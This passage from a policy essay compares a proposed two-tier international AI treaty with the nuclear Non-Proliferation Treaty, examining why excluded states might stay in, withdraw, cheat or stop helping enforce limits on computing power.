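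If Kaplow is right, a race between the leaders could cause widespread defection even if it directly pushed out only one or two states. Suppose that one of ten excluded states leaves an AI treaty whatever the others do, the next leaves once one has gone, the next once two have gone, and so on. Then all ten leave. But if the second state would stay until two had gone, only the first leaves. Kaplow's result concerns nuclear weapons programmes, however, so it doesn't show that unkept disarmament promises have the same effect.

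### What else kept states in

The number of nuclear-armed states was the same in 2021 as thirty years earlier, according to Scheinman (2021). Scholars credit a shared norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, cooperation between the major powers, and American security guarantees, among other causes. A study by Bleek and Lorber, reported in Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), supports the common view that a state with such a guarantee has less reason to want its own bomb.

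A guarantee against attack could also help an AI treaty. Japan might accept exclusion more readily if it trusted the United States to defend it against a China with better AI. But a guarantee would not replace the income Japan gave up by not developing its own systems, and it might even make Japan want the United States to keep racing. Knopf discusses the same worry about nuclear weapons, that American cuts might frighten allies into arming. His project on security assurances found that allies tended to judge assurances by their relationship with Washington and the extent of defence cooperation, rather than the size of the US arsenal. If so, the United States could probably limit its AI development without losing its allies' trust, provided it consulted them.

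States outside any alliance would be harder to reassure. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons protect a state from a rival with better AI, an unallied state might respond to exclusion by seeking them.

Threats have also worked, mostly against states that depended on the country making them. In the mid-1970s South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened its reactor financing and their security relationship. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that a civilian nuclear programme gives a state some of the skills to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly to the state.

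The effect of civilian assistance seems to depend on what the state receives. Stafford and Trager think such assistance helped convince Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. But Kaplow and Robert Brown studied the IAEA's aid projects since 1972 and found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the work of producing and reprocessing reactor fuel. States that already wanted a bomb may have asked for this help, so the aid may not have caused their decision. Still, it is safer to sell a state fuel than to teach it to enrich uranium. For AI, the safer form of assistance would be access to finished models, because a state given many advanced chips and engineers to run them could train its own.

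### Which reasons would carry over to AI

Kroenig's finding may not apply to AI. Once the United States had thousands of warheads, another thousand made little difference to a country like Sweden, but the returns to AI capability may not diminish in this way. If capability doubled every four months, after three years the leaders' systems would be 512 times as capable as an excluded state's frozen systems. If the greater capability gave the leaders more wealth and military power, the disadvantage of being excluded would grow every year.

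Racing could also increase what a state gives up by leaving. Suppose a state loses 10 from exclusion in the first year, and the loss doubles each year. By leaving, it would recover this loss but give up imported chips and services worth 40 a year. It would gain by leaving in the fourth year, when the loss reaches 80. If the value of the chips and services also doubled every year, it would never gain by leaving. The leaders could therefore race without driving this state out as long as they shared enough of what they built. The state would also recover less than the example assumes, because without imported chips it probably could not build frontier AI.

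That barrier depends on the United States and China both refusing to supply a state that leaves, and their rivalry would make such refusals harder. A Quincy Institute brief describes Russia and China as obstructing non-proliferation sanctions they once supported. If an excluded country fell out with the United States, China might see a chance to win a customer, even though its chips are inferior.

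Excluded states would also suffer from any catastrophe the leaders caused. This gives them a strong reason to object to the race, but not an obvious reason to join it, since another developer would add to the danger. However, their own restraint protects them less as the leaders become more reckless. If the leaders together have a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe, an excluded state that joins the race with an independent 1% chance of causing one adds 0.81 percentage points to the total risk. If the leaders' chance is 65%, it adds only 0.35 points.

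### Withdrawal, evasion and refusal to enforce

The NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Formal withdrawal from an AI treaty would probably be rare too, because it would alert everyone, and suppliers would cut the state off before it could replace its chips.

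A state that stayed in and cheated would keep its supplies. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme as a member of the NPT, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Under an AI treaty, a government could cheat by renting computing power through a front company or improving a published model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that many advanced models are at least partly open source. A model improved this way would not put a small state at the frontier, but it could still be dangerous.

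Stafford and Trager's model of secret research may make cheating look less attractive than it would be. They assume a laggard can't make much use of hidden discoveries without revealing them, and that a failure during testing would expose the laggard. But a government could use a secret AI system for intelligence work or cyber defence for years without showing it to anyone.

The third possibility is that excluded states would obey the ban themselves but stop helping to enforce it. Knopf's argument about fairness is most convincing here, because officials can express resentment with little risk to themselves by delaying an inspection or not asking who rents a data centre. Malaysia, for example, might not want to build superintelligence but might also have little interest in policing foreign customers for two countries that accepted no limits of their own.

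An AI treaty would need this kind of help more than the NPT does. The NPT's rules have hardly changed since 1968, so it can survive a failed conference. An AI treaty's limits on computing power would have to keep falling as training methods improved. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes many of its thresholds as guesses that need further study. Excluded states would have to keep accepting tighter limits while the United States and China trained larger models. If they refused, as they might after a few years, the ban would become obsolete even if no state broke it.

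### When an unrestrained top tier could hold

A two-tier treaty can keep nearly all its members while the leaders build up their arsenals, as the NPT did. An AI treaty might do the same for some years if Washington and Beijing both denied chips to any state that left, and if excluded states got access to AI services that improved along with the leaders' own. Those states would also need protection from military threats and some assurance that suppliers would not cut them off over an unrelated dispute. They would have to agree at the start to a formula for tightening the limits, so that the treaty didn't depend on a new consensus every year.

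The arrangement would become harder to maintain as the race went on, because the two leaders would have to cooperate on enforcement while treating each other as the main danger, and falling training costs would make the chip controls less effective. An accident could end it sooner. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the NPT opened for signature, so non-nuclear states have never had to decide whether to stay in the treaty after one of the five permitted nuclear states caused a catastrophe on their territory.
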